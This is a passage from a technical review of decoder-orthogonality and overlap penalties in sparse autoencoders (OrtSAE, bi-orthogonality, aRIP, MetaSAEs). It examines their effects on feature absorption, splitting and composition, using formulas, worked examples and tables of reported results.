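Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, brought the encoder into the penalty. Their SAE has two levels. Each top-level latent, such as "dog", has its own small SAE for more specific concepts, such as breeds, which runs only when the top-level latent is active. The penalty applies to the top level. If $e_i$ is the encoder row of latent $i$ and there are $m$ top-level latents, it is

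$$L_{ortho} = \frac{1}{m^2 - m}\sqrt{\sum_{i \neq j} \left(e_i^\top d_j\right)^2}$$

The product $e_i^\top d_j$ measures how much latent $j$'s output would activate latent $i$ if the SAE encoded its own reconstruction. When the product is zero, latent $j$ has no direct effect on latent $i$ in that second pass. Muchane and colleagues call this bi-orthogonality, and they hoped it would prevent a dictionary from having several latents for "dog". The encoder rows of two such latents would respond to each other's decoder columns, so the penalty would apply even if OrtSAE happened to put them in different chunks. The penalty still allows two decoder columns to be close together if each latent's encoder row is orthogonal to the other's decoder column.

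Using both matrices also avoids dependence on the coordinates chosen for activation space. Stretching or skewing the space changes the angles between decoder columns, so a pair at right angles in one set of coordinates may overlap in another. But every product $e_i^\top d_j$ stays the same if the encoder rows undergo the matching inverse change. Penalties on the decoder alone depend on the ordinary angles in activation space, and Hu and colleagues argue that a language model's training objective does not single those angles out as meaningful.

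The evidence that this penalty helps is weak. Muchane and colleagues wanted latents that combine cleanly, but they knew of no good way to measure this and were unsure whether the penalty achieved it. To test the penalty, they removed it from a version trained on Gemma 2 2B's unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token the model can output, and inspected the latents for words such as "Queen" and "Chicago". The latents and their hierarchy looked about as good without it. Their full model had less absorption than a standard SAE, but the two also differed in architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

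The penalty reduced the number of dead latents, those that never fire, and Muchane and colleagues kept it for that reason. With it, well under 1% of latents failed to fire in a million tokens. This is a little surprising because the published formula divides by such a large number. With 16,384 latents and no product above 1 in size, the penalty is at most 0.00006 before it is multiplied by its weight of 0.1. The Adam optimiser may explain the effect, because it scales up small gradients. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so even a tiny gradient from the penalty could move it until it starts firing.

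### Latents that respond to the same input

Low coherence is hard to achieve across a whole dictionary, but many latents never fire on similar inputs. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore penalise overlap only where the data make it relevant. They start from the restricted isometry property (RIP), another classical condition for recovering sparse codes. For a small $\delta$ and every code $z$ with at most $k$ active latents, it requires

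$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

so that decoding a code roughly preserves its length. Checking every combination of latents is impossible at this scale. The approximate version, aRIP, covers only combinations that occur in the data, specifically the latents active on either of two inputs.

The training penalty simplifies this further. For each input, it takes the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest encoder outputs before the SAE discards all but $k$. For columns of length 1, the formula reduces to

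$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \neq j}} \cos^2(d_i, d_j)$$

This penalty is the same kind of sum as the full pairwise penalty, but it covers only a small group of latents that are candidates for reconstructing one input. If $k$ is 40, the group has 80 latents. In 768 dimensions, 80 decoder columns can all be mutually orthogonal, so the penalty can reach zero for a single input even though the whole dictionary cannot be orthogonal.

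Nelson and colleagues wanted SAEs that give the same results when retrained with a different random seed. They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee this. For instance, if four different columns lie in one plane, either of two pairs can reproduce any point in that plane, so two encoders can achieve the same reconstruction while activating different latents. They also prove that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique if aRIP holds, reconstruction error is low, and the codes are varied enough. When they later formalised the proof with software that checks each step, they found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak and had to replace it.

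Nelson and colleagues tested the penalty on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, an image model. All the SAEs they compared had 4,096 latents and allowed both positive and negative activations, so opposite ends of an axis didn't need separate latents. The last two columns of the table show how far two training runs agreed on which latents were active, measured as the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For the last column, they replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that searches for a sparse code using only the decoder.

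| Model and penalty | Overlap $R(S)$ | Agreement, SAE's encoder | Agreement, search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, without | 0.183 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia, with | 0.114 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| DINOv2, without | 0.159 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2, with | 0.130 | 0.585 | 0.386 |

For random directions, the expected overlap among 80 latents is 79/768, or 0.103. The penalty brought the Pythia dictionary's overlap most of the way to this value, much as OrtSAE's penalty did for nearest neighbours. Reconstruction error barely rose. The better-separated dictionaries made the search algorithm's codes more consistent on both Pythia and DINOv2. The encoder's codes became more consistent on DINOv2 but less consistent on Pythia.

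The Pythia result is direct evidence that decoder geometry can improve without improving which latents the encoder activates. Nelson and colleagues tried a more powerful encoder that refines its code over five steps. It reduced reconstruction error but lowered agreement on Pythia further, to 0.375. They therefore suspected the training process rather than the encoder's capacity.

### Which penalties detect absorption?

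The earlier parent-and-child example shows how much these choices matter. Under full absorption, the parent latent has encoder row $p - c$ and decoder column $p$, while the child latent has an encoder row along $c$ and a decoder column along $p + c$. The last column of this table is calculated directly from that pair, before any weighting or averaging over the dictionary.

| Penalty | Comparisons | Opposed directions | Matrices | Charge for the absorbed pair |
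|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrtSAE | Nearest neighbour in a chunk | Free | Decoder | 0.5 for each latent |
| *Superposition Without Interference?* | All pairs in a random sample | Charged | Decoder | 0.5 for the pair |
| Muchane and colleagues | All pairs | Charged | Both | 0 |
| Nelson and colleagues | All pairs among the strongest latents on an input | Charged | Decoder, with the encoder choosing the latents | Usually none |

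Bi-orthogonality does not penalize absorption at all in this example. The product of the parent's encoder row with the child's decoder column is $(p-c)^\top(p+c)$, which is zero, and so is the product of the child's encoder row $c$ with the parent's decoder column $p$. The products are also zero at every partial level of absorption in the family that Chanin and colleagues analysed. As the child's column takes on more of the parent's direction, the parent's encoder row changes by exactly the amount needed to keep their product at zero.

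The aRIP penalty misses absorption for a different reason. The parent latent's encoder output is zero when both features are present, and the child's is zero when only the parent feature is present. The two latents are therefore unlikely to be among the 80 strongest on the same input, so the penalty doesn't compare them. In partial absorption, the parent latent stays weakly active, so both could be among the 80.

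The theorem behind aRIP, which guarantees near-unique codes, also doesn't cover a dictionary that represents a hierarchy such as "short" and "starts with S" without absorption. The theorem assumes that, for every latent, two inputs can share only that latent. If "short" and "starts with S" each had a latent that fired whenever it should, any two inputs containing "short" would share both latents, which breaks the assumption.

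## Can latents stay redundant when their decoder directions are far apart?

OrtSAE's penalty acts only on the directions that latents add to the reconstruction. Jin and colleagues object that this addresses absorption indirectly, through the decoder, although absorption is defined by which latents the encoder activates. In a table comparing methods, they still accept that OrtSAE offers an intuitive solution to absorption, though not to splitting, and they say that it guarantees a solution to neither.

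The test for absorption that Chanin and colleagues designed shows how little geometry the definition involves. They find the latents that best detect a first letter, then collect the tokens on which all of those latents stay off although a linear probe recognises the letter. Such a token counts as a case of absorption if one other latent matters much more than the rest for the model's spelling, and if that latent's cosine with the probe exceeds 0.025. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, about one random direction in nine passes that threshold. (This figure and the worked examples below are calculations rather than published results.)

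### How the penalty affects the encoder

Jin and colleagues are right that the penalty can train the encoder only through the reconstruction error, but this indirect effect could be strong in the parent-and-child example. Their proof that L1 and TopK favour absorption assumes that separate and absorbed latents reconstruct the input equally well. That assumption fails once the penalty has turned the child's column all the way to $c$, because the squared error is then 1 if the parent latent doesn't fire.

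With an L1 term, the penalty for firing the parent latent to remove that error is usually small. Chanin and colleagues used an L1 coefficient of 0.00003 in their main synthetic experiment, which was enough to cause absorption when nothing else favored either arrangement but is tiny compared with an error of 1. In a BatchTopK SAE, firing the parent uses up one of a limited number of active latents. For orthogonal columns of length 1, a latent firing at strength $s$ removes $s^2$ of squared error, so replacing the weakest latent that the SAE currently keeps with the parent lowers the error if the parent is stronger. If the limit is smaller than the number of features on a typical token, some features will be left out whatever the encoder does, and latents may mix correlated features, as in *Sparse but Wrong*.

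There is also a gap in how the error reaches the encoder. For a latent that is active on an input $x$, gradient descent changes its encoder row in proportion to

$$\left(d_i^\top (x - \hat{x})\right) x$$

A latent gets no such correction from an input on which it is off, whether a ReLU or BatchTopK turned it off. If absorption is complete, a missing $p$ therefore does not directly change the parent's encoder row, however large the error.

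The repair has to start on inputs where the parent feature is unusually strong. With the encoder row $p - c$, an input of $1.2p + c$ gives the parent latent an activation of 0.2. If the child's column is now $c$, the reconstruction still lacks most of $p$, and correcting this error makes the encoder row less negative along $c$. The parent latent then starts firing on inputs where the parent feature is slightly weaker, which produce further corrections. In a BatchTopK SAE, even the first activation must be large enough to be kept. Preventing the problem should be easier than repairing it, because a penalty applied from the start of training can act while both latents still fire.

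Absorption falls under OrtSAE, so the indirect effect seems to work in practice. When Jin and colleagues added their own penalty, which acts on activations, to an OrtSAE, the absorption rate fell only from 0.061 to 0.052. Across five OrtSAE runs with different seeds, their 95% confidence interval extended about 0.02 either side of the mean, so this difference could be noise. If penalizing the decoder left most absorption in place, the added penalty should have reduced it more.

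### Redundancy with low cosines

A decoder penalty is less help when redundant latents have little overlap to begin with. Suppose an SAE has a separate latent for each of many words that start with S, but none for "starts with S" in general. Let the decoder column for word $i$ be

$$d_i = a\,p + \sqrt{1 - a^2}\;c_i$$

where $p$ is the "starts with S" direction and the directions $c_i$ are specific to each word. If they are all at right angles, the cosine between any two columns is $a^2$. With $a = 0.71$, it is 0.5, which the penalty would notice. With $a = 0.3$, it is 0.09, about the level of a latent's nearest neighbour among random directions. If two latents each had a cosine of 0.12 with a shared direction, as the "short" latent had with the probe for S, that direction would add only 0.014 to the cosine between them.

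Latents can therefore share a good deal even when the average cosine is low. OrtSAE's mean nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.112 could arise even if every latent shared a component of weight 0.33 with a partner. Large families are a little easier to detect. In a family of a hundred latents with $a = 0.3$, chance differences between the word-specific parts would bring each latent's cosine with its closest relative to about 0.14. If the dictionary also had a latent for $p$ itself, its cosine with every member of the family would be 0.3, giving the penalty a larger similarity to reduce. Ordinary splitting is the difficult case because the general latent has disappeared.

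The sparsity term favours keeping the family. On a word whose activation has length 1, one latent fires at strength 1. Separate latents for $p$ and $c_i$ would both have to fire to represent the same activation, with a total strength of 1.25. If some other pressure removed $p$ from all the decoder columns, the error would be only 0.09 on each word, so training would only weakly favour bringing back a "starts with S" latent, and the SAE might stop representing the letter.

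Two latents can also be redundant with a cosine of exactly 0. Suppose the model has one feature along $f = (u + v)/\sqrt{2}$, where $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, and the SAE has one latent for $u$ and another for $v$. Both fire at 0.71 whenever the feature is present at strength 1, and neither ever fires without the other. A single latent along $f$ would do the same job. (If $u$ and $v$ varied in strength independently, the SAE would need both latents, and they would not be redundant.)

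| | Family sharing a component of 0.3 | Pair that always fires together |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.09 | 0 |
| Active latents (L0) | 1 | 2 |
| L0 with the redundancy removed | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation (L1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| L1 with the redundancy removed | 1.25 | 1 |
| Effect of the sparsity term | Keeps the family | Favours merging the pair |

Sparsity favours merging the redundant pair, in line with Dorrell's result that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another is active. But a decoder penalty could hinder the merging. If the column at $u$ turns gradually towards $v$, the total activation starts to fall at once, and an L1 term rewards this, which favours continuing the turn. In a BatchTopK SAE, the reconstruction stays exact and both latents stay active for most of the turn, so there is no benefit until the second latent becomes weak enough to drop out. The penalty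 rises as soon as the two columns become each other's nearest neighbours. An OrtSAE could therefore keep the pair apart, with one extra latent active every time the feature occurs.

Jin and colleagues' penalty would do little better in either case. It acts on activations, but it weights any two latents by their squared decoder cosine, which is 0.008 for two members of the family and 0 for the pair.

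### When the encoder and decoder disagree

A commenter on Till's post gave a small example that shows how different the two matrices can look. The inputs are a feature A at $(0,1)$, a feature B at $(1,0)$, and both together at $(1,1)$. The commenter wrote out an encoder with three latents, one for each input:

| Latent | Encoder row | Encoder bias | Decoder column needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A without B | $(-1, 1)$ | 0 | $(0, 1)$ |
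| A and B together | $(1, 1)$ | −1 | $(1, 1)$ |
| B without A | $(1, -1)$ | 0 | $(1, 0)$ |

On each input, exactly one latent fires, with strength 1. On $(1,1)$, for example, the three encoder sums are 0, 2 and 0, and the bias reduces the second to 1. The commenter doubted that an orthogonality penalty would discourage this solution, because the latents are already mostly orthogonal.

That is true of the encoder rows. The middle row is at right angles to the other two, which point in opposite directions, so OrtSAE's formula would give them a penalty of 0. But to reconstruct the inputs, the decoder needs the columns in the table. The middle column has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the others, so the penalty on the decoder is 0.5. The example therefore supports Till's choice of the decoder, at least for detecting combinations.

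However, the decoder columns don't determine which latents fire. With the same three columns, another encoder could represent $(1,1)$ by activating the latents for A and B and never activating the middle one. The reconstruction would be just as good and the penalty would still be 0.5, even though only one of the SAEs uses a latent for the combination.

In the fully absorbed parent-and-child pair, each latent's encoder row has a cosine of 0.71 with its own decoder column. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such asymmetry might help to detect absorption, but they warn that it could have other causes. Asymmetry is also common: in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the mean cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57. The cosine was lower for latents with close neighbours. The paper attributes this to interference, because when directions overlap,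 the encoder has to detect what distinguishes one latent from another. This correlation suggests that well-separated columns tend to go with simpler encoder rows, which is encouraging for decoder penalties, but it doesn't show that forcing the columns apart would simplify the encoder rows.

A more direct remedy is to make the encoder and decoder share their weights, so that the encoder cannot learn its own. This eliminated absorption in the four-feature synthetic problem described earlier. It also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where the feature directions had cosines of about 0.1 in magnitude. The SAE recovered all ten directions, although it could no longer reconstruct the inputs perfectly.

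Tied weights work because the decoder has to match the encoder. To keep the parent latent off when the child is present, the encoder row has to subtract $c$. The decoder column then contains $-c$ too, so the latent reconstructs the parent badly when the parent occurs alone. If the shared vector is $(p - c)/\sqrt{2}$, the squared error on $p$ alone is 0.5. In the four-feature problem, the parent occurred alone four times as often as it did with the child, so that error would far outweigh any benefit from lower activity.

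This result is promising, but the toy experiment did not include combinations of independent features or activations from a language model. The mean of 0.57 suggests that encoder and decoder directions differ substantially in real SAEs, so tying them would probably hurt reconstruction. A softer version could encourage them to be similar while allowing small differences. Even with exact tying, the two latents along $u$ and $v$ would still fire together.

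### Penalising columns that are easy to rebuild

Comparing columns two at a time can also miss a latent that combines many others. If a column is an equal mixture of eight orthogonal columns, its cosine with each is only 0.35. A second SAE trained on the dictionary's columns could detect this, because it learns to reconstruct each column from a few shared directions. Researchers had already used this method to break down latents from trained SAEs, such as "Einstein", before Levinson (2026) made it part of training in *MetaSAEs*.

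The penalty for latent $i$ depends on how well the second, or meta, SAE reconstructs its decoder column $d_i$. If the reconstruction is $\hat{d}_i$, the penalty is

$$q_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the error grows, at a rate that $\sigma^2$ controls. The main SAE's loss includes the average of $q_i$ over all latents, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_2$. Training alternates between the two SAEs:

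1. For 10 steps, the main SAE trains on the language model's activations while the meta SAE stays fixed. The penalty pushes each decoder column away from its current reconstruction.
2. For 5 steps, the meta SAE trains on the new decoder columns and learns to rebuild them again.

The main experiment used layer 20 of GPT-2 large. The main SAE had 20,480 latents, with an average of 64 active at once, and the meta SAE had 1,800, with an average of 8. The meta SAE is too small to memorise every decoder column, so it has to learn directions that many columns share.

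This gives it some chance of detecting the family of latents that share a component of weight 0.3. A single meta-latent along $p$ could rebuild 9% of each column's squared length, which would raise the penalty from 0.37 to 0.40 when $\sigma^2 = 1$. The increase is small, but it adds up over the whole family. A side effect is that the method may also penalize the plain "red" latent. If many columns contain "red", the meta SAE is likely to learn that direction and can then easily rebuild the plain latent too. The penalty also still depends only on the decoder, so it does nothing about two orthogonal latents that always fire together.

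### Measuring which latents fire together

Levinson did, however, measure firing directly, using the phi coefficient. For latents that fire on $N_i$ and $N_j$ of $N$ tokens, and on $N_{ij}$ of them together,

$$\varphi_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}N - N_i N_j}{\sqrt{N_i(N - N_i)\,N_j(N - N_j)}}$$

This is the correlation between two on-off variables. It is 1 if the latents always fire together, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they fire together less often than chance would predict. Levinson averaged its absolute value over about 209 million pairs of latents on 35 million tokens. The measurement used a fixed firing threshold for each latent because a BatchTopK latent's activity on one token otherwise depends on the rest of the batch.

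The table shows the change in mean $|\varphi|$ relative to an ordinary SAE with the same dictionary size and L0.

| Penalty weight $\lambda_2$ | $\sigma^2 = 0.3$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | $\sigma^2 = 3$ | Increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.9% | −3.8% | −3.5% | 1.8–3.5% |
| 0.3 | −1.5% | −7.5% | −4.4% | 5.5–9.3% |
| 1.0 | +3.8% | +2.8% | +2.6% | 13.1–19.6% |

The best setting reduced mean $|\varphi|$ by 7.5%, but the strongest penalties increased it, contradicting Levinson's statement that the effect grows steadily with the penalty's weight. Levinson's explanation is that the strongest setting forces directions apart even when their overlap reflects real structure in the data. At the best setting, reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Substituting the SAE's output for the original activations raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary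 SAE. A control with the meta SAE but no penalty showed no consistent change, so the penalty itself appears to cause the effect.

Even the 7.5% reduction in mean $|\varphi|$ may overstate the penalty's effect. The baseline SAE's mean was 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs, trained independently, averaged 0.00215 and varied by only about 0.00001. The best penalised SAE's mean was about 0.00210, roughly 2% below that average, and Levinson chose its setting from nine, mainly by this measure.

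The measure is also a poor guide to absorption. In Chanin and colleagues' synthetic data, the parent occurs in 25% of samples and the child in 5%, always with the parent. If both latents fire whenever their features occur, $\varphi$ is 0.40. Under full absorption, they never fire together and $\varphi$ is −0.11, so repairing absorption would increase $|\varphi|$. The measure also barely detects clean splitting, because two latents that each fire at the average rate in Levinson's SAE but never together have a $|\varphi|$ of about 0.003, close to the mean over all pairs. Levinson acknowledges that separating one latent into two could raise or lower the total, and argues that the average mainly reflects the many small correlations between pairs.

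As a second check, Levinson measured how well written descriptions of the latents matched their activity. Given a description, a language model had to choose between a real example of the latent firing and one whose most strongly activating words had been replaced with random ones. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. With the penalty, the mean rose from 0.230 to 0.248, an improvement of 7.6%. If the score is the proportion of right answers minus the proportion of wrong ones, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.4%. When Levinson matched latents between the two SAEs, the latent from the penalised SAE scored higher in 51.6% of pairs. With more than 20,000 pairs, the average difference is statistically clear but small.

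The individual examples don't show whether the penalty separates blended concepts or produces ordinary feature splitting. In the ordinary SAE, one latent fired on several uses of "let". The penalised SAE had separate latents for suggestions such as "Let's go", for transitions such as "Let me now turn to", and for permission. Levinson takes this as evidence that the penalty separates concepts that a single latent had blended, because the original latent's activity correlates with that of all three replacements. But ordinary feature splitting would produce the same pattern, just as a "maths" latent correlates with the "algebra" and "geometry" latents that replace it. The replacements also don't always have better descriptions. The original latent for "too" scored 0.727, while its replacements for "too hot" and "me too" scored 0.681 and 0.174.

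Levinson also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 latents, but stopped the runs comparing settings before they converged and used only 5 million tokens to measure co-firing. Changes in $|\varphi|$ were small and mixed, except for clear increases at the strongest penalty weight. The setting that worked best on GPT-2 large raised description scores by 8.6% in a sample of about 1,000 latents, and no other setting clearly improved them. Levinson treats these results as indicative only.

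One Gemma example shows that latents can still fire on the same tokens after a penalty on the decoder. The ordinary SAE had a single latent for "cookies". The penalised SAE had one for the food and two for the web technology, which splits the web sense in two. The original latent's $\varphi$ was 0.741 with the food latent and 0.875 with one of the web latents. For latents that fire rarely, $\varphi^2$ is a lower limit on the share of the original latent's tokens on which the other latent also fires, so the food latent fires on at least 55% of those tokens and the web latent on at least 77%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the two latents must fire together on at least 31% of the original latent's tokens.

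## Does the penalty reduce splitting, absorption and composition?

OrtSAE's penalty clearly lowers absorption on the standard test. The evidence that it reduces splitting is much weaker, and most of the evidence on composition comes from measuring the same decoder directions that the penalty changes. The results come from Korznikov and colleagues, who proposed OrtSAE, and Jin and colleagues, who retrained it as a baseline for a competing method. Confirmation from the second group counts for more because it had no reason to favor OrtSAE.

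Both groups worked mainly on layer 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Korznikov and colleagues tried eight values of L0 from 25 to 130 and reported their main results at 70. Jin and colleagues tried four values from 60 to 120 and gave the most detail at 100, where they repeated the training with different random seeds. Each group also trained SAEs on a deeper layer and on other models. BatchTopK is the most informative baseline because OrtSAE differs from it only in the penalty. Both groups measured absorption with *SAEBench* (2025), a public suite of tests for SAEs.

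### Absorption

The absorption test, described in the previous section, uses first letters because the correct answer is always known. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens whose first letter a linear probe classifies correctly. A rate of 0.2 means that the letter latents miss about one in five of these tokens because another latent represents the letter instead.

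The table gives published rates and percentages calculated from them, except in the first row. The rates there are calculated from the drop that Korznikov and colleagues reported, which was 0.17, or 65%.

| SAEs trained on | L0 | BatchTopK | OrtSAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Korznikov and colleagues** | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 70 | about 0.26 | about 0.09 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 70 | 0.220 | 0.095 | 57% |
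| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 70 | 0.148 | 0.070 | 53% |
| **Jin and colleagues** | | | | |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, mean over seeds | 100 | 0.191 | 0.082 | 57% |
| The same layer, 1 billion tokens | 100 | 0.215 | 0.106 | 51% |
| The same layer, more varied text (The Pile) | 100 | 0.192 | 0.063 | 67% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 100 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 33% |
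| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 100 | 0.0074 | 0.0034 | 54% |

The penalty lowered absorption in every comparison, usually by half to two thirds. In the runs with several seeds, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.167 to 0.215 for BatchTopK and 0.062 to 0.102 for OrtSAE, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On Qwen3-8B, absorption is rare even without the penalty, and the 54% reduction amounts to four tokens in a thousand.

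The 65% reduction in the first row doesn't fit well with another result in the same paper. Korznikov and colleagues reported absorption rates between about 0.15 and 0.20, at the same L0 of 70, in the runs described earlier that varied the number of chunks. The main experiment used 8 chunks, so its rate should be in that range, not 0.09. If the BatchTopK rate was 0.26, a rate of 0.15 would be a reduction of 42%. The retraining supports a reduction closer to 65%, but it isn't conclusive because it used an L0 of 100. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption becomes more common as L0 falls, so rates at 70 should be somewhat higher.

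On Llama-3-8B, the two groups report nearly identical rates for BatchTopK but different rates for OrtSAE (0.070 and 0.098). The intervals on Gemma imply that single OrtSAE runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.015, so chance could account for much of this gap. The difference in L0 may also contribute. It is reasonable to expect the penalty to remove about half of the absorption in a new model, though the reduction could be much larger or smaller.

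Noise of this kind is a problem across SAE evaluation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared four variants of one architecture, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 benchmark scores separated the variants with any confidence, and on several scores the best variant was different for each seed. The audit left out the absorption test, which Chanin regards as a way to diagnose one fault and not as a general measure of quality. The seed intervals from Jin and colleagues are therefore the best check on noise in the absorption scores, and the difference between OrtSAE and BatchTopK is well outside those intervals.

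A lower absorption rate could still overstate the improvement. Chanin and colleagues call their test conservative because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorption or where the letter latent fires weakly. The penalty could produce more of these weak-firing cases by turning full absorption into partial absorption. In the parent-and-child example, lowering the cosine between the two decoder columns from 0.71 to 0.60 would let the parent latent fire at a quarter of its normal strength. The test would then stop counting that token, although most of the absorption would remain.

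A weak activation is better than none, but it can be hard to tell from noise. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but also faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat". A threshold high enough to remove such faint activations would also remove many partly absorbed cases. Neither group reported how strongly OrtSAE's letter latents fire on the tokens they recovered.

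The original absorption test switches off the absorbing latent to confirm that the model relies on it to name the letter. This step stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer. The layer 20 rates presumably come from a version of the test without this step, so they are weaker evidence that the absorbing latents affect what the model does.

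### Splitting

Korznikov and colleagues reported no count of feature splits. Jin and colleagues did, using a procedure that Chanin and colleagues had designed for the same first-letter task:

1. Train a probe to recognise a letter from the single most useful latent.
2. Train it again with the two most useful latents, then three, and so on.
3. If an extra latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, count it as another part of a split.

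For example, if an SAE has separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, the score jumps when the probe gets the second one. The final measure is the average number of latents per letter, so the measure is 1 for an SAE with no detected splits.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK scored 1.096 ± 0.072 and OrtSAE 1.058 ± 0.022. For the whole alphabet, that is 28.5 latents against 27.5, a difference of one letter in 26. The intervals overlap, and the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. (Jin and colleagues state that they used five seeds, but the averages fit four runs of 26 letters and cannot come from five.)

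The next table converts their scores into the number of latents beyond one per letter. Each figure outside the first row comes from a single run.

| Extra latents across 26 letters | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, mean over seeds | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| The same layer, 1 billion tokens | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The same layer, The Pile | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
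| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

OrtSAE had fewer splits than BatchTopK in five settings and the same number in the sixth. The drop from five to one on Llama-3-8B is larger than the variation of one or two latents between BatchTopK runs on Gemma. This consistency is mild evidence that the penalty reduces splitting, at least for letters.

The test was unlikely to give a convincing result, though, because on layer 12 BatchTopK had only 2.5 extra latents on average, and the penalty could not have removed more than that. Two or three letters crossing the 0.03 threshold would be enough to produce or erase the whole effect. Chanin and colleagues found more splitting at lower L0, so a comparison at an L0 of 25 or 40 would give more splitting to reduce. Testing more concepts would also help, since an SAE may not split letters the way it splits "maths" or "punctuation".

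A score near 1 can also hide severe splitting. Suppose an SAE splits a letter evenly among 100 latents, each of which fires only on its own word. The best single latent then fires on 1% of the letter's tokens, for an F1 score of 0.020, and the best two together reach 0.039. The gain is less than 0.03, so the procedure stops and records one latent, just as it would for a letter with no splitting. The same happens for any even split among 64 or more latents.

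The absorption test would detect most such cases. The latent chosen for the letter would stay off on nearly every token, and a latent for the particular word would fire instead. This would count as absorption if the word latent's direction overlapped slightly with the probe's. OrtSAE's low absorption rates therefore make it unlikely that its low split counts miss many families of this kind.

The decoder cosines also rule out large-scale splitting into latents that share the same direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses a formal model of this kind of splitting, in which the narrower latents divide a general latent's inputs among themselves and all keep its exact decoder direction, so any two of them have a cosine of 1. On layer 12, OrtSAE's mean nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.104, so at most about a tenth of its latents could share a direction with another latent.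 For BatchTopK, the mean was 0.333, so up to a third could. But latents for algebra and geometry probably point in somewhat different directions, and the cosines can't rule out such splits.

### Composition

The two groups used four indirect measures of composition rather than counting latents for combinations such as "red square". All four depend only on the decoder columns. The figures below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 100 for the first row and 70 for the others.

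| Measure | What it computes | BatchTopK | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour cosine | Average similarity of each column to its closest neighbour | 0.333 | 0.104 |
| MetaSAE explained variance | How well a second, smaller SAE can rebuild the columns | about 0.40 | about 0.34 |
| Clustering coefficient | How often two columns similar to a third are similar to each other | Higher | Lower |
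| Unique latents | Share of columns with no close match in the other SAE | 1.5% | 9% |

Jin and colleagues use the nearest-neighbour cosine as their composition score. OrtSAE's loss contains the square of almost the same quantity, so a low score mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The score would be low even if the latents fired on the same combinations as before.

The MetaSAE measure is less circular. Like Levinson, Korznikov and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder columns, but they used it only to measure a finished dictionary. This second SAE had a quarter as many latents as the first and rebuilt each column from an average of four shared directions. A high explained variance suggests that many of the first SAE's latents are combinations of these directions. At layer 12, explained variance was 0.06, or 15%, lower for OrtSAE than for BatchTopK. At layer 20 the difference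 was larger, with 0.340 for OrtSAE and 0.490 for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, and 0.316 and 0.461 on Llama-3-8B.

However, columns can be hard to rebuild just because they have nothing in common, whether or not they represent anything. A MetaSAE with 16,384 latents could copy a quarter of the 65,536 columns exactly and so explain about 25% of the variance even if every column were random. OrtSAE's explained variance of 0.340 isn't far above that. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which introduced MetaSAEs, also tested whether the decompositions made sense by giving a language model descriptions of the parts and asking it to pick the matching latent from five. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues used the explained variance without a similar check.

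This measure can rank SAEs differently from the nearest-neighbour cosine. On Llama-3-8B, a basic ReLU SAE appeared to have more composition than BatchTopK by mean cosine (0.517 against 0.327) but less by MetaSAE score (0.413 against 0.461).

To compute the clustering coefficient, Korznikov and colleagues drew a graph linking every two decoder columns whose cosine exceeded a threshold. The coefficient is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples (groups of three columns joined by at least two links). They varied the threshold to compare graphs with similar numbers of links, so OrtSAE's lower coefficient doesn't just reflect its lower average cosine. It suggests that the penalty breaks up tight groups of columns as well as single pairs. But the graph doesn't show when the latents fire, so this result describes only the decoder.

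### The "9% more distinct features"

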